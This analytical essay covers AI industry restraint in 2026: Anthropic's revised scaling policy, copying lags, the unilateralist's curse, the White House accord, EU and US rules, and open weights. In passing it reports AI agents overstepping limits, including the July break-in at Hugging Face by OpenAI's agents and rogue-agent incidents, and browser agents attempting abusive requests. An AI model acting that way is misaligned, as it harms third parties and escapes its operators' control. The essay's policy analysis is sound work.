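From 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release dangerous models until it had adequate safeguards, pausing if necessary. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, omits that promise. Anthropic blamed a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if all developers held back but no developer can achieve this alone. It wrote that if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the cautious developer would lose its ability to do safety research. It said this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for.

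Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons. The first is that some safeguards may be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND has said that protecting a model's weights from the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies. The second is that it is hard to prove a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause. Anthropic's models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't show that the risk is low, but passing them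 doesn't show that it is high either. Laboratory trials take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish.

The policy had always contained an exception for competitors' behaviour, and the exception grew over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published through the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up recklessly. From the second version, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer was about to reach a dangerous level of ability without equivalent protection. Strong safeguards were the default in both versions. Anthropic now starts from more modest promises and will add the stronger safeguards if its competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

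OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements, and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also says it will keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

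Anthropic listed its remaining commitments about competitors in an appendix:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | To delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make that strong argument | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay until it does |
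| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

When people say others will copy a feature, they usually have in mind several companies that are close together, at least one of which has weak safeguards. The table does not cover that situation, and Anthropic did not promise to delay in it. In April 2026 Anthropic added a sentence saying it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and the sentence is also in the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The promises to delay also apply only to models that could take over or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. An agent that can shop online would qualify only if the model inside it did.

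Anthropic's policy makes the argument that "others would do it anyway" harder to use. If Anthropic judges that the industry's models pose a high risk and goes ahead partly because its contribution to that risk is small, it must publish a comparison with competitors, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report.

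### What critics reply

Williams and Freund think the collective action problem is real, but they worry that by giving up a pause, Anthropic has lost a credible way to signal that it considers the danger serious, one that might have pushed others to act. They don't expect the same reaction to a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and releases the model anyway. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

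Even so, they ended up more positive than they began, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. The old promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had become dangerous, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause. They prefer an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would break.

Williams and Freund also point out that Anthropic could have promised more without falling behind. For example, it could have set a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or required the board to approve the release of very capable models. A collective action problem can excuse a company from steps that would make it lose its competitive position, but these would have little effect on Anthropic's. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning for it harder than it was in early 2026.

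Some people who favor continuing development think who leads the race matters more than how fast it moves. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gave the example of a developer who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going well if they develop it quickly, but only about 60% if anyone else in the race does. By those estimates, stopping alone would make a good outcome less likely.

The result changes if stopping might slow everyone else down. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 95%, and that your stopping has a probability s of causing one. Stopping is then the better choice if:

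0.95s + 0.60(1 − s) > 0.80

This holds when s is above about 0.57. The 95% is invented, and few people would put s that high today, but the calculation shows that the two sides disagree about whether competitors would treat a pause as an opportunity or some of them would treat it as a warning.

The 80% and 60% are also open to doubt, because every developer can make the same calculation and cast itself as the safe one. Another commenter, Afterimage, expected Amodei to believe that the risk would be very low if his own company reached superintelligence first. If the heads of five companies all believe this about their own companies, all five will race, and at least four will be wrong about being the safest.

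### What a fast copy is evidence of

A copying lag runs from a launch to a matching copy. To judge restraint, we also need the independent-arrival time, which runs from the day a developer could have launched a feature to the day someone else would have released a similar one if that developer had said nothing. Call the copying lag C and the independent-arrival time A. If the developer keeps silent about the feature for a period W, the public has to wait for:

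delay = min(W, A)

The wait ends when the developer or someone else launches, whichever comes first. Holding back can therefore gain at most A, the time until someone else launches. The copying lag doesn't affect this gain.

How long a developer can delay a feature by holding back depends on when someone else would have come up with it, not on how quickly outsiders can copy it. Suppose copying takes two days. If nobody else would have thought of the feature for 200 days, a developer that keeps quiet for a year delays it by 200 days. If a competitor was going to launch the same thing next week, keeping quiet delays it by only a week.

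Fast copying can even strengthen the case for holding back if the main worry is a version without safeguards. That version appears after C if the developer launches, and after A at the earliest if the developer stays silent, so silence delays it by at least A − C. For any given A, faster copying makes this minimum delay longer.

In practice, the time it takes to copy a feature is related to the time it would have taken someone else to invent it independently, because the same conditions make both easier. Hugging Face could build its research agent so quickly because the loop, the tools and a good enough model already existed, and anyone else could have combined them. A one-day copy is therefore some evidence that someone else would soon have invented the feature, but the date of the first similar product is much better evidence.

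For OpenAI's Deep Research, those dates are known:

| What OpenAI could have kept back | Others with something similar | The most that silence could have gained |
|---|---|---|
| The idea of a web research agent | GPT Researcher in 2023; Google's Deep Research in December 2024 | Nothing |
| Its launch score on GAIA, with any model | Claude Sonnet 4, 3.5 to 7.5 months after OpenAI's launch | Probably at least 3.5 months |
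| Its launch score on GAIA, with open weights | Tongyi DeepResearch, 7.5 months after | Probably at least 7.5 months |

The last two rows assume that OpenAI's launch did not slow its competitors down, so they would have needed at least as long without it. That is plausible, since the launch gave them a product to study and a score to beat, though a launch can also discourage competitors who had hoped to be first. The gain in performance was also modest, as the best earlier system was less than four points behind on GAIA. OpenAI would also have had to hold back o3, because a fairly simple scaffold around it later came close to Deep Research on another test.

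By holding back, OpenAI could not have kept research agents from the public, but it might have delayed a better one by some months. Large companies could not have delayed the arrival of always-on agents at all, because OpenClaw came out before any of them had launched one.

Holding back, by definition, includes keeping quiet about the feature. A developer that announces a feature and then withholds it, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, may lead others to build it sooner. This is a drawback of withholding publicly, which companies do partly to set an example.

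### When users move to copies

Delay is only part of the question, because some of the people who would have used the original will use a substitute instead. Suppose a company's shopping agent would make a million purchases a month, and one in a thousand would go badly wrong, for 1,000 harmful purchases. If the company withholds the agent, a share u of this use moves to copies that are r times as harmful per purchase, and nobody makes the other purchases with an agent. The harm is then u × r times what it would have been, so withholding the agent reduces harm only if:

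u × r < 1

If 30% of use moves to copies (u = 0.3) that are twice as harmful (r = 2), u × r is 0.6. The copies make 300,000 purchases, of which two in a thousand go wrong, so there are 600 harmful purchases instead of 1,000. If 60% moves, u × r is 1.2 and the number rises to 1,200. The copies are equally harmful per purchase in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how much they are used.

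The value of r depends on the kind of harm. When OpenAI trained Operator to ask for confirmation, the risk from its mistakes fell by about 90%. A copy with a similar model but no confirmations could have an r of about 10 for mistakes, and withholding the original would then increase the harm from mistakes if more than a tenth of its use moved to the copy. For deliberate abuse, r may be close to 1, because hCaptcha found that the well-known browser agents attempted nearly every abusive request anyway.

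The value of u varies too, and no public study seems to have measured it. A person who wants an agent for fraud has a good reason to install OpenManus and pay for an API key, while most people who want help with their groceries won't bother. So the share of harmful use that moves is larger than the share of users who move, and a calculation should use the harmful share. A competing company's finished product would attract far more ordinary users than free code, but it might also have better safeguards.

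This simple rule makes restraint look worse than it is in two ways. First, it assumes that nobody uses copies if the company launches, but launches prompt many copies. Suppose a quarter of the million purchases went through copies after a launch. The original would cause 750 harmful purchases and the copies 500, for a total of 1,250. Withholding the agent in the 60% case still leads to 1,200, slightly fewer than launching would.

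It also ignores the time before substitutes exist. If the company withholds its agent for a year and nothing similar appears for six months, there would be no harmful purchases in the first half of the year and 1,200 a month in the second, for a total of 7,200. The original assumption of 1,000 a month gives 12,000. Withholding the agent would therefore prevent 40% of the year's harmful purchases, even though the monthly number would be higher by the end of the year.

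None of this counts the agent's benefits, which people who don't switch to a copy would lose. For a feature that is mostly useful and slightly risky, those losses could easily outweigh the harm avoided.

### The unilateralist's curse

The independent-arrival time is short if many developers could release a feature and any one of them might. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, analyses situations where each member of a group can take an action that affects everyone, and each decides on their own judgement. Even if all of them are careful and well-meaning, some will overestimate the value of the action by chance. The most optimistic member then decides the outcome for the whole group. This resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the person who most overestimated the prize.

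Suppose releasing a feature would do more harm than good, and each of n developers has a probability p of wrongly deciding to release it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 developers each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to release a feature, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

If one of the 20 developers promises never to release the feature, the chance falls only to 62%. If just two developers could build it, the chance would start at about 10%, and a promise from one of them would halve it to 5%. The first case is roughly that of a scaffold, which thousands of people can write, so one developer's promise does almost nothing. Such a promise may help much more with a new ability that only a few companies' models have.

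Real developers tend to make the same mistakes because they read the same research, hire from one another and face similar customers. This makes one rash exception less likely than if they decided independently. Suppose there are twenty developers, and that in one case out of ten a feature looks so attractive that each has a 50% chance of releasing it, while in the other nine nobody does. Each developer's average chance is still 5%, but the chance that someone releases the feature is now only about 10%.

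Developers also react to one another. Competitors may rush to follow a release, but they may become more careful if a respected company holds something back and explains why. If one company's restraint lowered each of the other 19 developers' chance of releasing from 5% to 3%, the chance of at least one release would fall from 64% to 44%, almost entirely because of the effect on the others.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg conclude that people in this position should give weight to what others have decided. If several developers could have released a feature and chose not to, the next one should treat that as evidence against releasing it. This advice would be useful to anyone about to publish an open copy of a withheld agent, although companies also hold things back for commercial reasons. Requiring one other developer to agree before release would also help. In the first example, the chance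 that at least two of the 20 favour release is 26%.

The unilateralist's curse applies only if the release would be harmful. If a feature is beneficial and companies are being too timid, it is good that one of 20 developers will probably release it.

### "It makes no difference whether or not I do it"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover's 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" discusses a scientist who accepts a job developing chemical weapons on the grounds that someone else would otherwise take it. Glover distinguished this excuse from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter.

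Glover challenged the claim that small contributions don't matter by imagining 100 bandits who raid a village. If each bandit takes one villager's bowl of 100 beans, each has clearly harmed someone. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit can say he has harmed no one. But the villagers still go hungry, and Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his share of the total harm.

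The same reasoning applies to an open-source project with hundreds of contributors, or to an industry in which each company says it speeds up AI development only slightly. But it doesn't settle the scientist's case, in which another person would do exactly the same thing, so refusing wouldn't change the outcome.

But perfect replacements are rare. The replacement may come later, do the work less well or reach fewer people, and the scientist's refusal may influence colleagues. For AI agents, A, u and r measure part of these differences.

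Glover also considered a view from the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn that doesn't depend on consequences. A person may have to accept that lies will spread and even prevail, but can still refuse to spread them. On that view, a company could decline to build something because it doesn't want to be responsible for the harm, even if someone else will cause the same harm. The position is hardest to defend when the replacement is worse, as in the substitution example with u = 0.6 and r = 2, because other people then suffer so that the company can keep a clean conscience.

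### What one company's delay can buy

When a company delays training, dangerous capabilities can be delayed by much less time than the company waits. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week training delay. Lifland reports that it pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7% of the 42 days that Anthropic waits. The group thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

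One likely reason is that Anthropic has postponed a single training run without stopping its research, so it can use the six weeks to improve its methods. Other companies can also keep training.

The same forecasters expect more from Anthropic's trial of a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to develop more capable ones. They estimate that if the trial continued throughout the period of fastest progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short wait for every model can add up because each model helps build the next. These estimates are medians from very uncertain forecasts.

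The estimate of two to three days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic could still achieve its own aims of better security and alignment without slowing anyone else. CyberScoop quotes Amodei as saying he could extend the delay if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Extra time is more useful when defenders have a specific job to do. Suppose a new agent can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and defenders with early access can fix 50 a week. A ten-week head start would let them fix half the flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Anthropic limited its release of Mythos to give defenders this kind of head start. A head start helps less if users are slow to install the fixes, since a published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was.

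For other dangers, it is less clear what anyone would do with the time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said this was why he saw little sense in proposals to pause AI in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But he expects that time to come from coordination between companies, and it is far more than Anthropic has tried to gain alone.

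### Setting an example

One company's restraint can do more if others follow it. Anthropic points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first scaling policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so, and note that these frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees, and OpenAI matched the commitment the same day.

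Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and describes one way it works. When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

These examples mostly concern publishing policies and giving evaluators access, which cost much less than giving up a product. There is less evidence that companies copy expensive restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training after the rogue-agent incidents of summer 2026. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to show more concern about safety while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. The incidents had just alarmed both companies, so the pauses don't show that either followed the other.

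Companies can also copy bad examples. Anthropic and OpenAI both have policies that take account of weaker safeguards elsewhere, so one careless company could give several others a reason to relax their own. Mowshowitz adds that by racing to the front, Anthropic encourages others both to race and to adopt its safety practices. Amodei argues that a company has more influence when it leads, but he accepts that it can still set an example from behind. Mowshowitz takes that concession as a reason not to race so hard.

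A large company also influences what most people do with an agent and expect from it, because they use the features already in the products they have. If a popular assistant stops at the payment page, millions of people get used to approving each purchase, even though a few enthusiasts run a copy that buys without approval. Leaving a feature out of the main product can therefore achieve something even when anyone can download a substitute. This works only while the other large companies leave it out too, because a user can switch from one finished product to another in minutes.

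### Does copying weaken the race?

Copying also affects how much a company gains by being first. Suppose a lead earns a company an extra m a month, lasts for t months and costs k to achieve. Racing for it pays if:

m × t > k

If a company spends $2 billion to get there first and earns an extra $1 billion for each month it leads, a four-month lead leaves it with a net gain of $2 billion. If copies cut the lead to one month, it loses $1 billion. Fast copying should therefore make companies less willing to spend money on getting there first.

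A company has much more reason to rush its launch when it fears that competitors are building the same product independently than when it fears they will copy it. If competitors can only copy the product after seeing it, and copying takes four months, the company can delay its launch by six weeks and still have four months alone on the market. It loses six weeks of sales but none of its lead. If competitors are building the product independently, the same delay shortens its lead by six weeks.

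In *An open letter to Dario*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) proposed making copying immediate by legally requiring any model a company offers to the public to have open weights. Anthropic would have to publish Fable's weights on the day of release, and OpenAI would have to do the same with Astra. Gold argues that this would slow development, whereas the regulations Amodei wants would protect the largest companies, which can afford the lawyers to comply with them. In the formula, the rule works by reducing t. Competitors could sell access to the same model from the first day, so a company would gain much less by spending billions to be first.

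That would probably reduce investment in the most expensive models, since investors pay for training expecting to profit from selling access. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai already give away their weights and still release new models quickly. They spend far less than the leading companies, though, and follow methods that closed companies paid to discover, so they might slow down too if nobody paid for the discoveries.

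The larger problem is that Gold's rule exempts models that a company keeps to itself. A developer could use its best model privately to do research, write software to sell or build the next model, and offer the public only an older one. Amodei's main reason for wanting to slow down is that AI has begun to speed up its own development, which happens inside the companies. The rule would not restrict that work, and it would give companies a reason to keep more of their best models private.

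Gold's rule would also remove the longest copying lag, the months outsiders now wait for an open model that can match a new closed one. They would have the original on launch day, and anyone could train its safeguards away. New abilities might arrive more slowly, but attackers and defenders would get each released one at the same time.

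## Can developers or governments hold back together?

When one developer keeps a feature back, the public waits only until somebody else launches something similar. If several developers hold back together, the wait lasts until the first launch by an outsider:

delay = min(W, A_out)

W is how long the members hold back, and A_out is how long the fastest non-member needs to catch up. Suppose every company with a leading closed model withheld a new ability for a year. Epoch AI puts open-weights models about four months behind closed ones, so the public would probably wait at least four months. The wait could be longer, because non-members would have no launch to study and no outputs to distill. But if the ability came from a clever scaffold, the agreement would gain very little time, because anyone who can program could build one.

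### From an appeal to an accord

Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. One of his reasons was the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
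2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Only the first step was a commitment, and only Anthropic had made it at that point. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, according to Gold. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops AI models, also responded favourably. But it is much easier to agree that a slowdown is a good idea than to agree on which models to delay and for how long.

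The second step also has a legal problem. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, and acting for safety reasons may not be a valid defence. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

Government support took a different form on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. A company should have controls on its models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that hears from all of them. The controls should cover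 cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop models from breaking into systems in ways nobody intended.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company must form its internal team and hire an auditor. *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (CFi.CN, 2026) adds that the companies will publish a plan for technical controls by then and set minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that board reviews are also due in January. A company that misses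 a deadline faces no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

A company could meet every deadline in the accord without delaying any features. The accord could still help with later agreements on delay, because a company is more likely to wait if an outsider can confirm that its competitors are waiting. But Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai did not sign it, and neither did the volunteers who write open-source scaffolds.

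### Amodei's proposals for a law

In November, Amodei argued that voluntary promises were not enough because "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out what he wanted from legislation:

1. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
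2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine these models. The government could block a release, internal use or even training.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
4. A speed limit would stop AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.
5. The law would moderate how fast abilities advance across the industry.

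Amodei suggested two ways to achieve the fifth aim. A law could cap the computing power that companies use for research on new abilities, or it could block any model that reached a specified ability without matching safeguards. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei now prefers the second. This seems better for agents, because their abilities can grow without much more computation, as they did between DeepSeek's V3 and V3.2. A cap on computing power might not have covered that improvement, but a test of abilities would have detected it.

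Parekh calls the combined powers "something close to a license to train". He contrasts them with an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published the same day. Altman and Brockman wanted shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, and would raise those limits only as safeguards were shown to work. But they didn't specify a role for governments or a way to enforce the limits.

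Congress may take up some of this after Democrats gain control of both houses in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expected Trump to veto whatever they passed. Amodei also wants states to be free to go further than a federal law, so some rules could come from the states first.

All five principles apply to developers of frontier models, so someone who writes a new scaffold for an existing model would have no duties under them. A Chinese developer would be hard to inspect, and Amodei proposed other tools for China: controls on chip exports, blocks on remote access to data centres, better protection of model weights and a crackdown on distillation.

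Open weights pose a particular problem for a law like this. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that the release of an unsafe model should be "blocked or reversed". A closed model's release can be reversed, but nobody can recall downloaded weights, so a regulator would have to judge an open model's safety correctly before its release.

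### European law

The EU's AI Act already sets binding rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, and order its provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based.

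The Act exempts providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence from preparing the usual technical documentation for regulators and customers. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The provider must then test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents, as the developer of a closed model must.

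The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 is above that threshold and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is below it, though K2.5 is almost as capable. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, but it must decide case by case.

Scaffolds fall under a different part of the Act, the one on AI systems. This part mostly exempts free and open-source systems unless they serve a prohibited or high-risk purpose, or one where people must be told they are dealing with AI. A hobbyist who publishes a copy of Manus would probably have few duties, but a company that sells the same software to screen job applicants would have many more, because the Act treats recruitment as high-risk.

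Enforcement abroad is harder than the wording suggests. The Commission has much more power over a company with European customers, offices or bank accounts than over a developer who puts weights on a website and earns nothing in Europe.

### China's restrictions on OpenClaw

China's government responded to OpenClaw, an open agent, within weeks of its becoming popular. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the industry ministry had warned that badly configured copies could expose users to cyberattacks and data leaks. The ministry advised organisations to check which of their installations were open to the internet and to control who could log in. In March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-run companies, including the largest banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers.

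These measures restricted some of OpenClaw's users but not the software itself. Meanwhile, local governments in Shenzhen and Wuxi were proposing subsidies for businesses that built on it. China was therefore encouraging people to use the agent while keeping it away from sensitive computers, which falls far short of holding back the technology.

### The American argument over Chinese open weights

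The US government spent much of 2026 deciding how to respond to models it could not order anyone to withhold. In June, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, which would require American firms to get a licence to supply them. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

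Moonshot's Kimi K3 revived the question in July. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), citing Axios, describes officials weighing limits on government purchases, cybersecurity warnings and regulatory pressure as alternatives to a ban. It also says that putting a company on the Entity List would effectively block American access to its technology. That is doubtful for weights already online, because the list mainly controls what Americans send to a company, and someone who downloads a free file sends the company nothing.

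Two groups wrote open letters against a broad ban on Chinese open-weight models. Huxiu's *美国科技行业联名反对封禁中国开放权重模型，称其已成基础设施* (2026) reports that 179 start-ups signed the first, on 22 July, and that nearly half of the start-ups surveyed had built products directly on these models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other organisations signed the second two days later.

The second letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), compared open weights to the open-source software that supports most of the internet. The signatories also denied that closed models are inherently safe, warning that they "can be breached, misused, or fail" (quoted in Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). They wanted targeted legal and commercial remedies against companies that unlawfully extract value from closed models, instead of sweeping restrictions.

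OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, points out that the leading sellers of closed models would gain most from a crackdown. OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic had still not signed on 28 July, when Huxiu counted 133 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026).

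Both sides had money at stake. 吕 (2026) notes in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* that Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, and that free models lower what Meta's closed competitors can charge. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations based on the assumption that customers would keep paying for closed models.

Anthropic's absence from the letter doesn't prove that it wanted a ban. The measures Amodei listed against China in November concern chips, data centres, security and distillation, not downloads. But The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) argues that the combination of compulsory testing and protection of weights would indirectly limit open releases, because most open publishers, unlike a large closed company, cannot absorb the cost. It adds that Amodei had not addressed this.

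The US government chose narrower measures. As of mid-October, it had neither listed the Chinese model companies nor banned their models outright (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). It then ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. On 20 October, China's commerce ministry objected to the order and to sanctions on Chinese companies over alleged theft of trade secrets (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

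Private companies could keep using the models. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that were hard to track. It also found that the United States had no competitive open alternative at the same price. Its first recommendations are to build one and to find out which models organisations are running.

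The measures so far cover very different people and layers:

| Measure | Whom it binds | Open-source scaffolds | Open weights | Foreign developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Six American companies, by promise | No | Only the signatories' own | No |
| Amodei's proposed law | Developers of frontier models | No | Yes, at the frontier | Hard to enforce |
| EU AI Act | Providers on the EU market | Mostly exempt | Light duties, or full ones for systemic risk | Yes, on paper |
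| China's OpenClaw restrictions | State bodies and state-run companies, as users | Yes | Not the target | Yes, through their software |
| US order on Chinese AI | Federal civilian agencies, as users | If Chinese | If Chinese | Chinese companies |

Only the two restrictions on users clearly cover a free scaffold, and they apply only inside state-controlled organisations. To restrict anyone else, governments would have to target the things an agent needs to run.

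### What remains once the files are public

Computing power is the hardest of these to replace. By restricting access to it, a government can make it difficult to train a large model or offer one to millions of people. In November the US issued rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips and servers, as ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports. The rules are meant to stop Chinese developers from renting hardware abroad that they cannot buy.

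Moonshot suspended new consumer subscriptions on 19 July because it was short of computing power, according to a headline alongside 吕's article. Eight days later it published K3's weights, and anyone with a large enough cluster could run the model without Moonshot's servers. The shortage of chips therefore limited Moonshot's own service but not copies on other people's machines. Chip shortages also do little to restrict the use of models small enough to run on a desktop computer.

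A cloud company can go further and close the account of a customer whose agents attack others. But it would first have to notice the attacks, and customers who rent whole servers have good reasons not to want the company reading their work.

Sites that host code and weights can remove a file, which makes it harder for new users to find and for existing users to update, but they cannot delete copies that people have already downloaded. In early 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and within about a week someone leaked the weights through a file-sharing network. Meta asked hosting sites to take copies down, but people kept sharing them. Removal works best in the first hours after a file is posted, or against software that needs frequent security fixes.

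Payment systems can restore a safeguard that a copied agent lacks. European law requires banks to check many online payments with two separate proofs of identity, such as a password and a confirmation on the customer's phone. An agent that doesn't ask its user to confirm purchases would still have to wait for the user to complete this check. The check applies regardless of who wrote the agent's scaffold or which model it runs. However, small payments can be exempt, and an agent that can read its user's messages may be able to retrieve a code sent by text.

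Login systems are weaker because the user often wants the agent to get in and may give it cookies from a logged-in browser, as Browser Use allows. Websites can still limit what a login permits, for example by asking for the password again before someone changes an address or transfers money.

A website can also refuse agents altogether. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over its browser agent, Comet, which shopped in customers' Amazon accounts. Amazon alleged that Comet posed as an ordinary Chrome browser, and that when Amazon blocked it, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block. In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep Comet out of those accounts, but an appeals court soon put the order on hold.

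Amazon could find and sue Perplexity because it is a company. An open-source agent may have thousands of users, each running a slightly different version from a home internet connection. A website would have to detect them one by one, and would risk blocking real customers. Courts and competition authorities also may not always side with a shop that refuses outside agents, because it may be protecting its own shopping assistant as much as its customers.

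### Objections to holding back together

Many critics object that collective restraint would concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford to comply, they could decide who gets the best agents and on what terms. Karpf asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all, especially under a plan proposed by the head of the company that is winning the race. A government with the power to stop a training run could also use that power against a company it disliked.

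Amodei responds to the second danger by proposing a defined administrative process, so that officials could not block models through "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That would help if companies could appeal to a court. It would do less to limit the concentration of business, since a fair process can still be too expensive for a small developer. Public funding for the tests, or rules that apply only to models above a high level of ability, would address that concern better.

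Researchers would also have fewer open models to work with. OpenCUA's developers started from Alibaba's open models, and Hugging Face's staff relied on an open model to investigate the July break-in. Companies can give trusted researchers special access to closed models, but they can withdraw it and rarely let outsiders retrain the weights.

A short wait before release, such as Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3, burdens researchers much less than a ban would. That wait did not make the model's safeguards hard to bypass, so a regulator might reasonably want a longer one for a model that could do serious harm. Older and smaller models could stay available in the meantime.

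Restraint in one country may also do little if other countries ignore it. A Chinese company does not have to obey an American limit, and a strict limit could let it take the lead. Amodei argues that export controls slow Chinese developers down, so democracies can exercise some caution without falling behind. Mowshowitz agrees, and lists three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment that Amodei supports. But the controls also make cooperation harder, because China regards them as an attempt to hold it back.

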